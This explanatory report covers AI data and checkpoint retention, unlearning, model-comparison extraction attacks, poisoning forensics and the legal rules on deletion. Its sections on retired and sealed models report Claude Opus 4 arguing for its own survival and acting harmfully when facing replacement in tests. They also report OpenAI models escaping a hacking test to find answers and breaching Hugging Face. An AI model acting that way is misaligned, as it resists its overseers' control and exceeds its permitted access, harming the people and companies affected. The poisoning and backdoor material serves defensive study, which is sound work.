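Removing several records at once makes the attack harder because the right-hand side of line 4 becomes a sum over all the removed records, each multiplied by its own error. If two people's records are removed, the attacker gets a blend of the two and can't separate them without other information about those people.

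### Recovering text from language models

The simplest language models only count how often each short run of words appears. Gao and colleagues trained models like this on 42,068 pieces of text, removed one at random and retrained. They looked for runs of words that had become less likely and joined the ones that overlapped. This recovered the entire removed text in the right order in 97.3% of 1,000 trials with three-word runs, and in 62.0% with two-word runs. The attacker only needed to query the original and retrained models, without access to their files.

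Modern language models don't store simple counts, so the comparison is less direct. Wu and colleagues attacked such models in the NeurIPS paper *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They made the old version by fine-tuning a model on a full dataset. Then they removed 10% of the data and fine-tuned the same starting model on the rest, which produced a new version that had never been trained on the removed texts. The attacker had the start of each removed text and the probability that each version gave to every possible next token.

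The attack scores each token as follows:

score = log p(new) + w × (log p(old) − log p(new))

Setting w to 1 is the same as using the old model alone. A larger w favours tokens to which the old model gives a higher probability than the new one does. The experiments used a w of 2.0 for Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and 1.4 for Llama 2.

Suppose a sentence about a patient could continue with "diabetes" or "asthma". In this invented example, the old model gives the two words probabilities of 40% and 30%, and the new model gives them 45% and 10%. The old model alone would pick "diabetes". With w at 2, the score ranks tokens by the square of the old probability divided by the new one, which is 0.36 for "diabetes" and 0.90 for "asthma". The attack picks "asthma" because removing the patient's record made that word much less likely.

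A very rare token can also get a high score by accident if the new model assigns it a probability close to zero. To prevent this, the attack ignores any token that was less than 1/100,000 as likely as the top choice under the old model.

The table shows how often each method recovered the missing part of a removed text in full.

| Removed texts | Model | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
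|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies | Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Having both versions more than doubled the rate in two of the three Phi-1.5 tests, but added only 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points for Llama 2. With Mixtral, a larger model, the rate on the biographies rose from 1.8% to 5.5%. The advantage shrank when the old version had trained on the data for longer, because it could then reproduce more of the text on its own.

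The old version is the main source of the leak in every row for Llama 2 and accounts for a large part of it for Phi-1.5. Deleting every copy of the old version would stop both direct extraction and the comparison, leaving an attacker with a success rate of 1.3% or less.

Wu and colleagues also made up 1,000 medical records and removed 100 of them. The attacker knew basic details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. Of the 100 removed records, the attacker recovered 14 in full from the old version alone, none from the new version alone, and 21 from both versions together. The model was trained on these records 11 times, more than in the other tests, so an attacker would probably recover fewer from a model trained on them fewer times.

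Removing more texts at once made little difference to the attack's results, probably because the attacker starts from a known piece of each text and so doesn't have to separate its effects from those of the others. Adding unrelated data during retraining lowered the success rate only slightly, even when there was ten times as much new text as had been removed.

### When comparing versions doesn't work

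Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, tried to recover images that had been removed from neural networks that classify images. Their attacker is a company that hosts the model for its developer and so receives the weights from before and after the removal. The attack treats the difference in weights as an estimate of the removed image's gradient, then adjusts a made-up image step by step until that image's gradient points in the same direction.

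The recovered pictures were often recognizable after approximate unlearning, but after full retraining they mostly weren't, unless the training set was tiny, such as eight images. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs produce different weights even on identical data. These differences hide the effect of one image. Regularized linear regression, which Bertran and colleagues mostly attacked, has only one best set of weights, so retraining adds no such noise.

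Wu and colleagues succeeded after full retraining, probably because they compared the models' predictions instead of the weights and already knew how each text began. In their tests, approximate unlearning gave the attacker less than full retraining did. Comparing versions of Phi-1.5 on the author biographies raised the rate from 7.0% to 12.0% after full retraining, but only to between 7.3% and 9.0% after approximate unlearning, depending on the method. The approximate methods had made the new version worse in general, which made the comparison less informative. So neither kind of unlearning is always safer when an attacker has the old version.

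Hu and colleagues also tested what an ordinary customer could learn through queries alone. The customer prepared ten test images for each of ten classes and looked for the class where the model had become less confident. When the developer removed a whole class and fully retrained, this method identified the right class in nine out of ten cases. When the developer removed only a tenth of a class, about five images, it was right in three out of ten. The method can reveal which class the deleted data belonged to, but not what any image looked like.

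### How could an attacker get both versions?

All four teams simulated the attacker, so their results show what someone with both versions could do, not how often anyone gets them. There are several plausible ways to get both.

**Open releases** are the easiest way to get both versions of a model. Anyone who downloaded the weights before the developer removed the data can keep them and download the retrained version later. Having both may give them extra information about the removed records.

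A company that hosts a model for a developer receives each new version and may keep the old ones. A thief who breaks in could take the old and new versions together. The intruder at Fireworks AI reached some customers' incomplete weights, but the company has not reported that these included versions of the same model from before and after an update.

A backup made before a model is retrained contains the old version. If the live service shows its next-token probabilities, someone who steals the backup can query the service and compare its probabilities with the old version's. If the backup is immutable, the developer can't delete the old version until the lock expires.

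Some developers keep an old version of a model available so that customers have time to switch. During that time, anyone with an account can query both the old and new versions and compare their answers. An attacker may still have saved answers from the old version after it closes, but these help only if they concern a person who later asks for deletion. If the service returns only text, without probabilities, the attacker has much less to compare.

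The two versions also have to be closely matched. In these experiments, they differed only in the removed data, except in the tests with added text. A normal upgrade may change the model's size, the training method and most of the data, and these experiments did not show that an attacker could pick out one removed record among those changes. Consecutive checkpoints from a large training run are also poorly matched, because they differ by everything the model trained on in between.

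The risk is therefore highest for a developer that fine-tunes a model on private records, gets a request to delete one, promptly retrains on the rest and keeps the old version. If the law required the developer to erase the record, the old version may still contain it. The developer could delete the old version once the new one works, though some unlearning methods need stored checkpoints.

### Differential privacy

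Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect a result. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning*, define it by comparing two datasets that differ only in one person's data. For any outcome of training, such as a model that completes a certain sentence, the guarantee is:

chance with the person's data ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance without the person's data has at most about a 2.7% chance with it, plus δ. If ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000 and the guarantee is very weak, although the real leak may be much smaller than the limit allows.

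The usual way to train a model with this guarantee changes each training step:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient above a set size, so that no example has too much influence.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise and use the result to update the weights.

The standard calculation adds up the possible privacy loss from every step, as if an observer had seen each update. The guarantee therefore holds against someone who steals every checkpoint from the run, so keeping 500 checkpoints instead of one doesn't weaken it. It also covers the optimizer state, because the training software calculates that from the noisy gradients.

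Retraining is a separate run, so it needs its own calculation. The new run doesn't use the removed person's data, and someone who compares the versions can learn no more about that person than the first run's limit allows. But everyone who stays in the dataset is now in two runs, and their protection weakens with each further retraining. If each run has an ε of 1, the simplest rule gives a total of 2, which raises the multiplier from 2.7 to about 7.4.

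Gao and colleagues show that differential privacy, with strong enough settings, prevents all of their attacks. They also note that training with it takes more computing and needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

Two of the teams added noise only when removing the data, with poor results. Wu and colleagues needed so much noise to cancel the attacker's benefit from comparing the old and new versions that the new model was barely better than it had been before fine-tuning. Even then, the attacker could recover about as much as from the old version alone. Hu and colleagues could blur the recovered images, but the model kept only about 93% of its accuracy. These tests show that a developer can't add differential privacy later to protect data that an old version has already memorized. They don't show how well it works when used from the start.

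Hu and colleagues got better results with a simpler step. After removing an image, they trained the model further on 100 extra images. At one learning rate, this blurred the recovered pictures about as much as the noise did, and accuracy rose by 17%. This method offers no mathematical guarantee, and they tested it only on small image models after approximate unlearning.

Differential privacy also leaves several things unprotected:

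- **Repeated data.** The usual guarantee covers one training record. If a person appears in five records, the limit on ε is five times as high, and an ε of 1 becomes 5, with a multiplier of about 148. A developer can set the limit per person instead, but it has to know which records belong to whom.
- **Facts that many people share.** A model can still learn a company's confidential pricing from thousands of its invoices, because no single invoice matters much.
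- **The original files.** Noise in training does nothing to protect the corpus, user logs or backups.
- **The model's abilities.** A stolen model trained this way works just as well for the thief as for the developer.

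## What is lost when data and checkpoints are deleted early?

Deleting old data and checkpoints early can leave a developer with no clean copy to return to after an attack and no way to find out how the attack happened. It can also make it harder to remove one person's data from a model, prove what data a model learned from, or study a retired model. Some of these tasks require the complete files, but others require much less.

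### Recovering from poison found six months later

Suppose an attacker poisons a stored corpus on March 1, and the developer finds out on September 1. The developer deletes its daily backups after 90 days but keeps a snapshot from each January 1 for several years.

| Date | What happens | Clean copies left |
|---|---|---|
| January 1 | The developer takes the yearly snapshot | Snapshot and daily backups |
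| March 1 | The poison enters the corpus | Snapshot and backups from before March |
| May 29 | The backup from February 28 expires | Snapshot only |
| September 1 | The developer finds the poison | Snapshot only |

On September 1 the oldest daily backup is from June 3, so every daily backup contains the poison. Daily backups help only if the developer keeps them for longer than the poison goes unnoticed, here 184 days, so even doubling the limit to 180 days would have failed. Monthly snapshots kept for a year would have included a clean one from February 1, and the developer would have had to store only 12 of them instead of 90 daily copies.

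Restoring the January snapshot loses everything added since, including two months of good data from before the attack. The developer can get much of this back by comparing the snapshot with the September corpus. If 300,000 of 10 million documents are new or different, staff have to check only 3% of the corpus. A list of hashes from January would identify the same 300,000 documents, but the developer couldn't use it to restore any that the attacker had overwritten.

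Models trained after March 1 may also contain a backdoor. With a checkpoint from February, the developer could resume training from there instead of starting again. *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends keeping versions of both training data and models for this reason, and rates the risk of not following its advice on poisoning as high.

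The January snapshot doesn't help if the poison was already in the data when the developer collected it. The developer also has to know roughly when the poison entered, or it can't tell which copies are clean.

### Tracing a poisoned model to its source

Investigators can sometimes trace a model's bad behaviour to the training examples that caused it. If the developer also has provenance records, those examples may lead them to an unreliable supplier or a hacked server.

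Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, built a tool that does this for classifiers. It needs the model, all the training data and one input that set off the attack. The tool looks for groups of examples, because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. It works as follows:

1. Estimate how each training example affected the model's final layer, using a gradient.
2. Split the examples into two groups with different effects.
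3. Train the model a little further so that it roughly forgets one group but keeps what it learned from the rest.
4. Give the model the attack input again. If it is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, that group is innocent and the tool sets it aside.
5. Repeat with the remaining examples until the tool can't remove any more.

The researchers tested six attacks on image and malware classifiers. At least 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poison (its precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poison (its recall). In one test, 5,000 of 50,000 images were poisoned. At the reported rates, the tool would find about 4,945 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean images. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on average, depending on the dataset. Attackers who knew about the tool could lower its precision and recall by less than 4%.

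Those conditions differ greatly from those in a large language model's corpus. The attacks that used mislabeled images had 10% poisoned data by default, whereas the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were a tiny share of the corpus. The tool also has to process every training example, which would take much more computation for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

Newer methods work on language models, but mostly with small fine-tuning datasets. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) poisoned 5% of 5,000 instruction examples with a trigger and a response that had the wrong sentiment. Its method, which compares the model's internal representations of the examples, found the poisoned ones with nearly 100% precision. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. Shan and colleagues' tool also uses gradients, so it might have the same problem.

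A trigger that works only in some contexts is harder to trace. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes a test with an 8-billion-parameter model in which some clean examples also contain the trigger, but in contexts where it does nothing. A search for the trigger phrase would flag these clean examples along with the poisoned ones. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) is about tracing unsafe code suggestions to the training files responsible. In one method it uses for comparison, a language model checks a batch of files, then smaller batches, until only single files are left.

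All of these methods need the training data. If a developer deletes the corpus after training and someone triggers a backdoor a year later, investigators may be able to confirm that the backdoor exists but not trace where it came from. The developer might then buy more data from the same supplier.

### Removing one person's data cheaply

Retraining a whole model each time someone asks for their data to be deleted takes a lot of computation. In an earlier paper also called *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a method that reduces this work by storing many more checkpoints.

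The developer splits the data into parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on each answer. The developer divides every shard into slices and trains on them one at a time, saving the model after each. If a person's record is in slice 31 of shard 7, the developer loads the version saved after slice 30, removes the record and retrains that shard's model from slice 31 onward. The other models weren't trained on the record, so they don't change.

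The researchers used 20 shards with 50 slices each. For a single request, sharding alone cuts the work to about a twentieth. Slicing saves less, because each stage trains on all the earlier slices again. If R is the number of slices, the average share of a shard's training that the developer has to repeat is:

2/3 + 1/(3R)

With 50 slices, this is about 67%. Together, sharding and slicing make removing one random record about 30 times faster than full retraining. The advantage shrinks when the developer handles many requests at once, because the requests fall in different shards. On average, eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards, and 39 requests affect about 17.

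| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

The large loss on ImageNet came from training each model on only a twentieth of a difficult dataset. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about 2 points. All of these models were classifiers, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still uses convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Neither paper's results show how well the method would work for a large language model.

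This privacy method makes the store much larger. Twenty shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 saved versions. If each were a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights alone would take up 140 terabytes. The developer also has to keep the rest of the training data to be able to retrain. Bourtoule and colleagues argue that the extra storage isn't a drawback, because disks cost much less than processors and teams already save checkpoints, but they were comparing costs and didn't count the risk of theft.

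A developer could get most of the benefit while storing far fewer versions of the model. Using five slices per shard instead of 50 would reduce the stored versions from 1,000 to 100, while the average share of a shard's training that has to be repeated would rise from 67% to 73%. The developer also has to delete the versions trained on the removed record, since an attacker could recover the record by comparing them with their replacements.

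### Proving what data a model learned from

A regulator or customer may want evidence that a developer trained a model on the data it claims. The developer can't provide this from memory or the final weights alone. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give an outside verifier the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier then runs three kinds of check.

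Before training, the developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a random number and hashes the result to get a number called a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character in one document would change the order completely, so the developer can't easily swap in another dataset afterwards.

**Recent memory.** A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. The verifier measures this as:

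memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

A model's memorization of each part of its training data should be highest at the first checkpoint after it trained on that part. Made-up checkpoints don't show this pattern.

The verifier repeats training between a few pairs of checkpoints and checks whether it gets nearly the same weights. The weights won't match exactly because hardware adds small random differences.

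The first two checks add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training if the verifier samples 1% of the data. Retraining takes additional computation, and the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run. The researchers tested the checks on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published Pythia checkpoints with up to 1 billion. The checks detected fake checkpoints, two training runs joined together, and data that the developer had secretly skipped.

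Choi and colleagues' checks can miss small edits to the weights and small amounts of extra data, so 250 poisoned documents could get through. Their method is therefore not a good reason to keep data for poison investigations. *PoTS* (2025), however, proposes checking individual training steps to detect backdoors in language models.

Verification doesn't require every checkpoint either. The GPT-2 run saved one every 1,000 steps, or 18 in all, compared with the 523 from Lablup's run. But giving all this material to a verifier creates another copy that someone could steal. The researchers suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The verifier would hold only hashes until the checks are run.

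### Why Anthropic keeps its retired models

In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on November 4, the company promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. The promise also covers models that it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Anthropic gives four reasons for reducing the harm from retiring models:

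- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival and took harmful actions when it had no other options.
- Some users prefer an older model.
- Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

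If Anthropic deleted a model's weights, it couldn't bring the model back later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

The promise covers a small part of what a developer stores, and doesn't mention training data, optimizer states or checkpoints from the middle of training. It also doesn't require Anthropic to keep old models in service, which would cost much more than storing their weights. The weights have a stated purpose, so keeping them isn't over-retention, but that purpose could last for decades. Any private data that the models memorized would stay in storage for just as long.

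Anthropic later went further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and to developers on request. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company hasn't promised to do this for every model. Keeping a model in service is a bigger security commitment than storing its weights offline.

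### OpenAI's sealed prototype

OpenAI kept a model that had caused serious harm but restricted access to it. Its models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills to look for the answers, then breached Hugging Face in July 2026. An unreleased research prototype did most of this. A week after admitting its models' role, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype from research access.

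Sealing a model stops ordinary use, but the model can still be studied or used again. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggested that OpenAI might have slowed or stopped this line of research. In its later technical report, OpenAI confirmed that on July 25 it had stopped training and running the prototype and its derivatives. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

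OpenAI had reported the weights locked down by July 23, but on July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. Even a company responding to a major incident can miss a copy, and a deletion order would have had the same problem.

Stored files also helped the investigation. OpenAI's staff had preserved files that the models left in an outside account, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same incident. Deleting the files immediately could have delayed that discovery, though they were neither training data nor weights.

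### When less than the full data is enough

A restricted archive would be enough for most of these purposes, because few need quick access. Hashes and samples can replace the full files for fewer of these purposes.

| Purpose | Hashes only | Random sample | Restricted archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a clean corpus | Can identify changes but not undo them | No | Yes |
| Tracing poison | No | Might contain a few poisoned examples | Yes |
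| Sharded retraining | No | No | Yes, if the developer handles requests in batches |
| Proving what data was used | Enough to check the seed | Enough for the memory check, if the verifier chooses it | Yes |
| Studying or reviving a model | No | No | Yes, and the weights may be enough |

A sample is a poor substitute for the full corpus when tracing poisoned documents. If 250 documents are poisoned and the developer keeps a random 1% of the corpus, the sample will contain two or three of them on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. Two or three documents might support a suspicion about a supplier, but a tool designed to find the whole set of documents behind an attack would probably fail.

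A developer proving what data it trained on can't choose the sample to be checked in advance, because it could train honestly on that part and lie about the rest. It has to keep the full data until the verifier chooses the sample. After the check, keeping a signed result may be enough, unless the law requires the underlying records or another verifier is likely to ask a different question.

At 32 bytes each, hashes for five billion documents would fill only 160 GB. But a thief who guesses the exact text of a document can hash it and see whether the hash is on the list. Calculating the hashes with a secret key prevents this as long as the thief doesn't get the key.

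How long a developer needs an archived corpus to trace attacks depends on whether models trained on it are still in use. If a company still fine-tunes a base model from 2024, a backdoor planted through that model's training data could affect the company's newest products, and investigators might need the data to trace it. If the only model trained on a corpus was a failed experiment that nobody uses or plans to revive, the developer no longer needs the corpus for tracing.

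## What does the law require developers to delete, and what must they keep?

EU data protection law requires developers to delete personal data once they no longer need it for its stated purpose. The United States has no general federal rule like this, but the Federal Trade Commission has penalized companies for keeping data too long and has sometimes made them delete models too. Legal duties to keep material mostly cover documentation, logs and evidence for lawsuits, and rarely the whole training corpus.

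### The EU limit on storing personal data

The storage limitation rule in Article 5(1)(e) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The organisation may keep the data longer for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics if it adds safeguards. The rule sets no fixed time limit, and it doesn't cover data that can't identify anyone.

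CNIL's *Taking data protection into account in data collection and management* (2024) applies the rule to AI. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, expects a developer to choose a retention period before the work starts and to justify it, for example by how long earlier projects took. It treats two phases separately:

- **Development** lasts from building the dataset to testing the finished model, which may take a few weeks or several months. Only authorised staff should have access. When they no longer need the data for daily work, the developer should normally delete it.
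- **Maintenance** covers later checks and improvements. The developer may keep only the data these need, stored apart from the training data. This can last several years if the risk to people is low.

The retention period applies to every copy, including a sample an engineer took to inspect. The developer can't extend the period indefinitely by starting new rounds of development. A purpose as open-ended as Cursor's "historical offline analysis" would be hard to fit into this scheme.

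CNIL accepts longer storage for safety audits and for measuring bias, but only if a description of the data or statistics about it wouldn't be enough. A developer could make a similar argument for keeping data to trace poisoning, since no summary can show which documents were poisoned. But CNIL doesn't discuss that purpose, and the developer would still need an end date for storage.

### Does the limit apply to the model too?

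Deleting the corpus may not be enough if the model has memorized personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that regulators should judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, according to SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024). A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in its training data or extract their data with queries.

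A model that fails this test contains personal data, so the storage limit applies to its weights and to every saved checkpoint that also fails. Wu and colleagues recovered invented medical records from an old model, and a result like that would make it hard to defend a claim that a model is anonymous.

Regulators can order a developer that trained on personal data unlawfully to delete the dataset or even the model, as *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* explains. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes that erasing data from a model can be technically complex. However, A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* reports that the earlier violation shouldn't make later use of the model unlawful if the developer has since anonymized the model and the later use involves no personal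 data.

### US penalties for keeping data too long

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC's *Complaint* against Blackbaud listed unfair data retention as a separate count from unfair security practices.

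Blackbaud sells fundraising and administrative software to customers such as charities and schools. In February 2020 an attacker got in with one customer's password, then moved through the company's systems for three months until an engineer noticed a suspicious login on a backup server. The unencrypted backup files contained complete customer records, even for former customers. Blackbaud had a retention policy but didn't enforce it, and had also kept data about potential customers for years longer than necessary. It paid the attacker about $235,000 in bitcoin for a promise to delete the stolen data, but could never confirm the deletion.

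FTC commissioners wrote in a statement on the Blackbaud case that keeping data indefinitely can attract hackers and make a breach more harmful. The final order in May 2024 required Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needed for its services and to adopt a retention schedule (FTC, 2024).

Because Blackbaud settled, no court ruled on the retention charge. The complaint also doesn't specify how many of the millions of people affected had records that Blackbaud should already have deleted. Deleting those records probably wouldn't have kept the attacker out, but there would have been less data in the backups to steal.

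The 2023 case against Amazon was more closely related to AI training. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it failed to delete all the transcripts. The recordings were useful for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. US rules on children's online privacy already barred companies from keeping such data longer than reasonably necessary for the service.

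Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, delete inactive child accounts and stop building or improving products with recordings covered by deletion requests. The FTC's announcement doesn't mention deleting models already trained on those recordings. In 2025 the FTC tightened its children's privacy rules to require a written retention policy and expressly forbid indefinite retention.

### Orders to delete models

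In other cases the FTC has required companies to delete models. Of these, its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company, most closely concerns keeping data too long. Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It also used some customers' photos to develop face recognition. The settlement required it to delete the deactivated users' photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

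A 2022 settlement required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built on data that a diet app had collected from children without proper consent. In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully.

None of these three orders involved a large language model. The same penalty would be much more expensive for a developer of one, which would have to discard a training run that may have cost tens of millions of dollars, along with any later models built on it. To obey such an order, the developer would also need records showing which models it had trained on the data.

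### What the EU AI Act requires developers to keep

Where a developer uses personal data, the GDPR and the EU's AI Act both apply, as CNIL's *AI system development* points out. The AI Act's longest record-keeping duties are for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires two main kinds of record:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The company that provides the system | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
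| Logs that the system creates automatically | The provider and the organisation using it, if they control the logs | Six months, unless another law says otherwise |

These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They start on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Developers of new general-purpose models, including large language models, have had to write technical documentation since August 2, 2025.

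The documentation must describe the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. A developer can write this down and then delete the data. The Act lets regulators ask for access to the datasets behind a high-risk system, so a cautious developer may want to keep them. But it sets no period for keeping them, and if they contain personal data, the GDPR limit still applies.

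The six-month minimum for logs can also delay deletion. A provider that would prefer to erase its logs after 30 days must keep them for another five months, and they may contain personal data.

### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

In the United States, a company that faces a lawsuit must suspend its routine deletion of relevant records, a step called a litigation hold. A court can also issue a specific preservation order, as it did after *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The court wanted to know whether chats that users deleted were more likely than other chats to contain evidence.

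On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to start preserving all output logs that it would otherwise delete, and to store them separately. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that this included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to have erased. Wang soon refused to reconsider, saying it was too early to decide whether the order was proportionate.

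According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and business customers who connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It exempted the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also had no effect on business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers.

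OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved on October 9. The company still had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

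OpenAI dates the remaining data from April to September 2025. The range probably starts before the May court order because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some April chats still existed when the order came. The court required OpenAI to keep the chats, so this wasn't over-retention, but they were as sensitive as before and their owners had tried to delete them. OpenAI stored them in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

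The lawsuit also created copies of older chats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI had to remove identifying details and give the sample to the publishers. The company objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

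OpenAI and the news publishers suing it disagree about whether it obeyed the May order. In a July 2026 request for penalties, the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats and, as a result, had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August, OpenAI asked the judge to reject the request and denied violating the order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

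A developer that deletes data automatically therefore needs a way to pause deletion. Maatman and colleagues advise building controls that can pause it for one region, product or group of users, so that a company can preserve the records relevant to a case while still deleting the rest.

### Deleting a dataset before a lawsuit

Authors who sued OpenAI have focused on Books1 and Books2, two collections of pirated books that OpenAI deleted in 2022, before any of these lawsuits. Legal Reader quotes Wang as writing that these collections are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted. OpenAI first said it deleted them because it no longer used them, then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice.

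In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose its lawyers' messages about the deletion. District Judge Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026) overturned that decision in February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026) quotes his finding that OpenAI had not revealed any protected material, so it had not given up its right to keep the messages private.

A judge faulted Anthropic for the opposite, keeping pirated books in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) concluded that developers lose whether they delete data or keep it.

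That conclusion seems too strong. Both companies' problems began with how they got the books, and much of the dispute over OpenAI's deletion concerned its changing explanations. A developer that deletes lawfully obtained data on a published schedule, and records why, should be in a much better position. It has to stop deleting data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit in which that data would matter.

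### How long chat services keep conversations

Developers' published terms differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The table gives terms as the companies stated them in 2025.

| Service | Stated period |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat |
| OpenAI's service for software developers | 30 days in OpenAI's logs by default |
| Claude, if the user allows training | Five years |
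| Claude, if the user doesn't allow training | 30 days |
| Gemini, for chats that human reviewers have checked | Up to three years |

Anthropic announced the five-year period in August 2025 for new and resumed chats. It said the longer period would support model development and help it detect misuse. Chats that users delete aren't used in future training. Google's three-year period applied even to chats that users had deleted from their own history.

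OpenAI's 30-day period starts only when the user deletes something, so an undeleted chat could stay in storage for more than five years. All of these periods have exceptions, such as legal duties, as the May 2025 order showed.

How long a service keeps chats greatly affects how much a thief could take. If use stays constant, a service that keeps every chat for five years stores about 60 times as many as one that deletes each after a month.

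### Example: a customer service model

Suppose a retailer with customers in France and the US fine-tunes a model on 200,000 old customer service chats and puts it into service in January 2026. In June 2026, an American customer sues, claiming that the model promised a refund. The case is still open in January 2027, when the retailer retires the model and replaces it with a newer one.

| Record | What the retailer should do |
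|---|---|
| The 200,000 training chats | Delete them, except any it still needs for a stated purpose |
| 2,000 chats with names removed, for testing the new model | Keep them in a separate store until a set date |
| Checkpoints from fine-tuning | Delete them |
| The disputed chat and related logs | Keep them until the case ends |
| Other service logs | Delete them when their stated period ends |
| The retired model | Keep it if the case may turn on how it behaved, otherwise delete it |
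| Description of the training data and test results | Keep it, since it needs little or no personal data |

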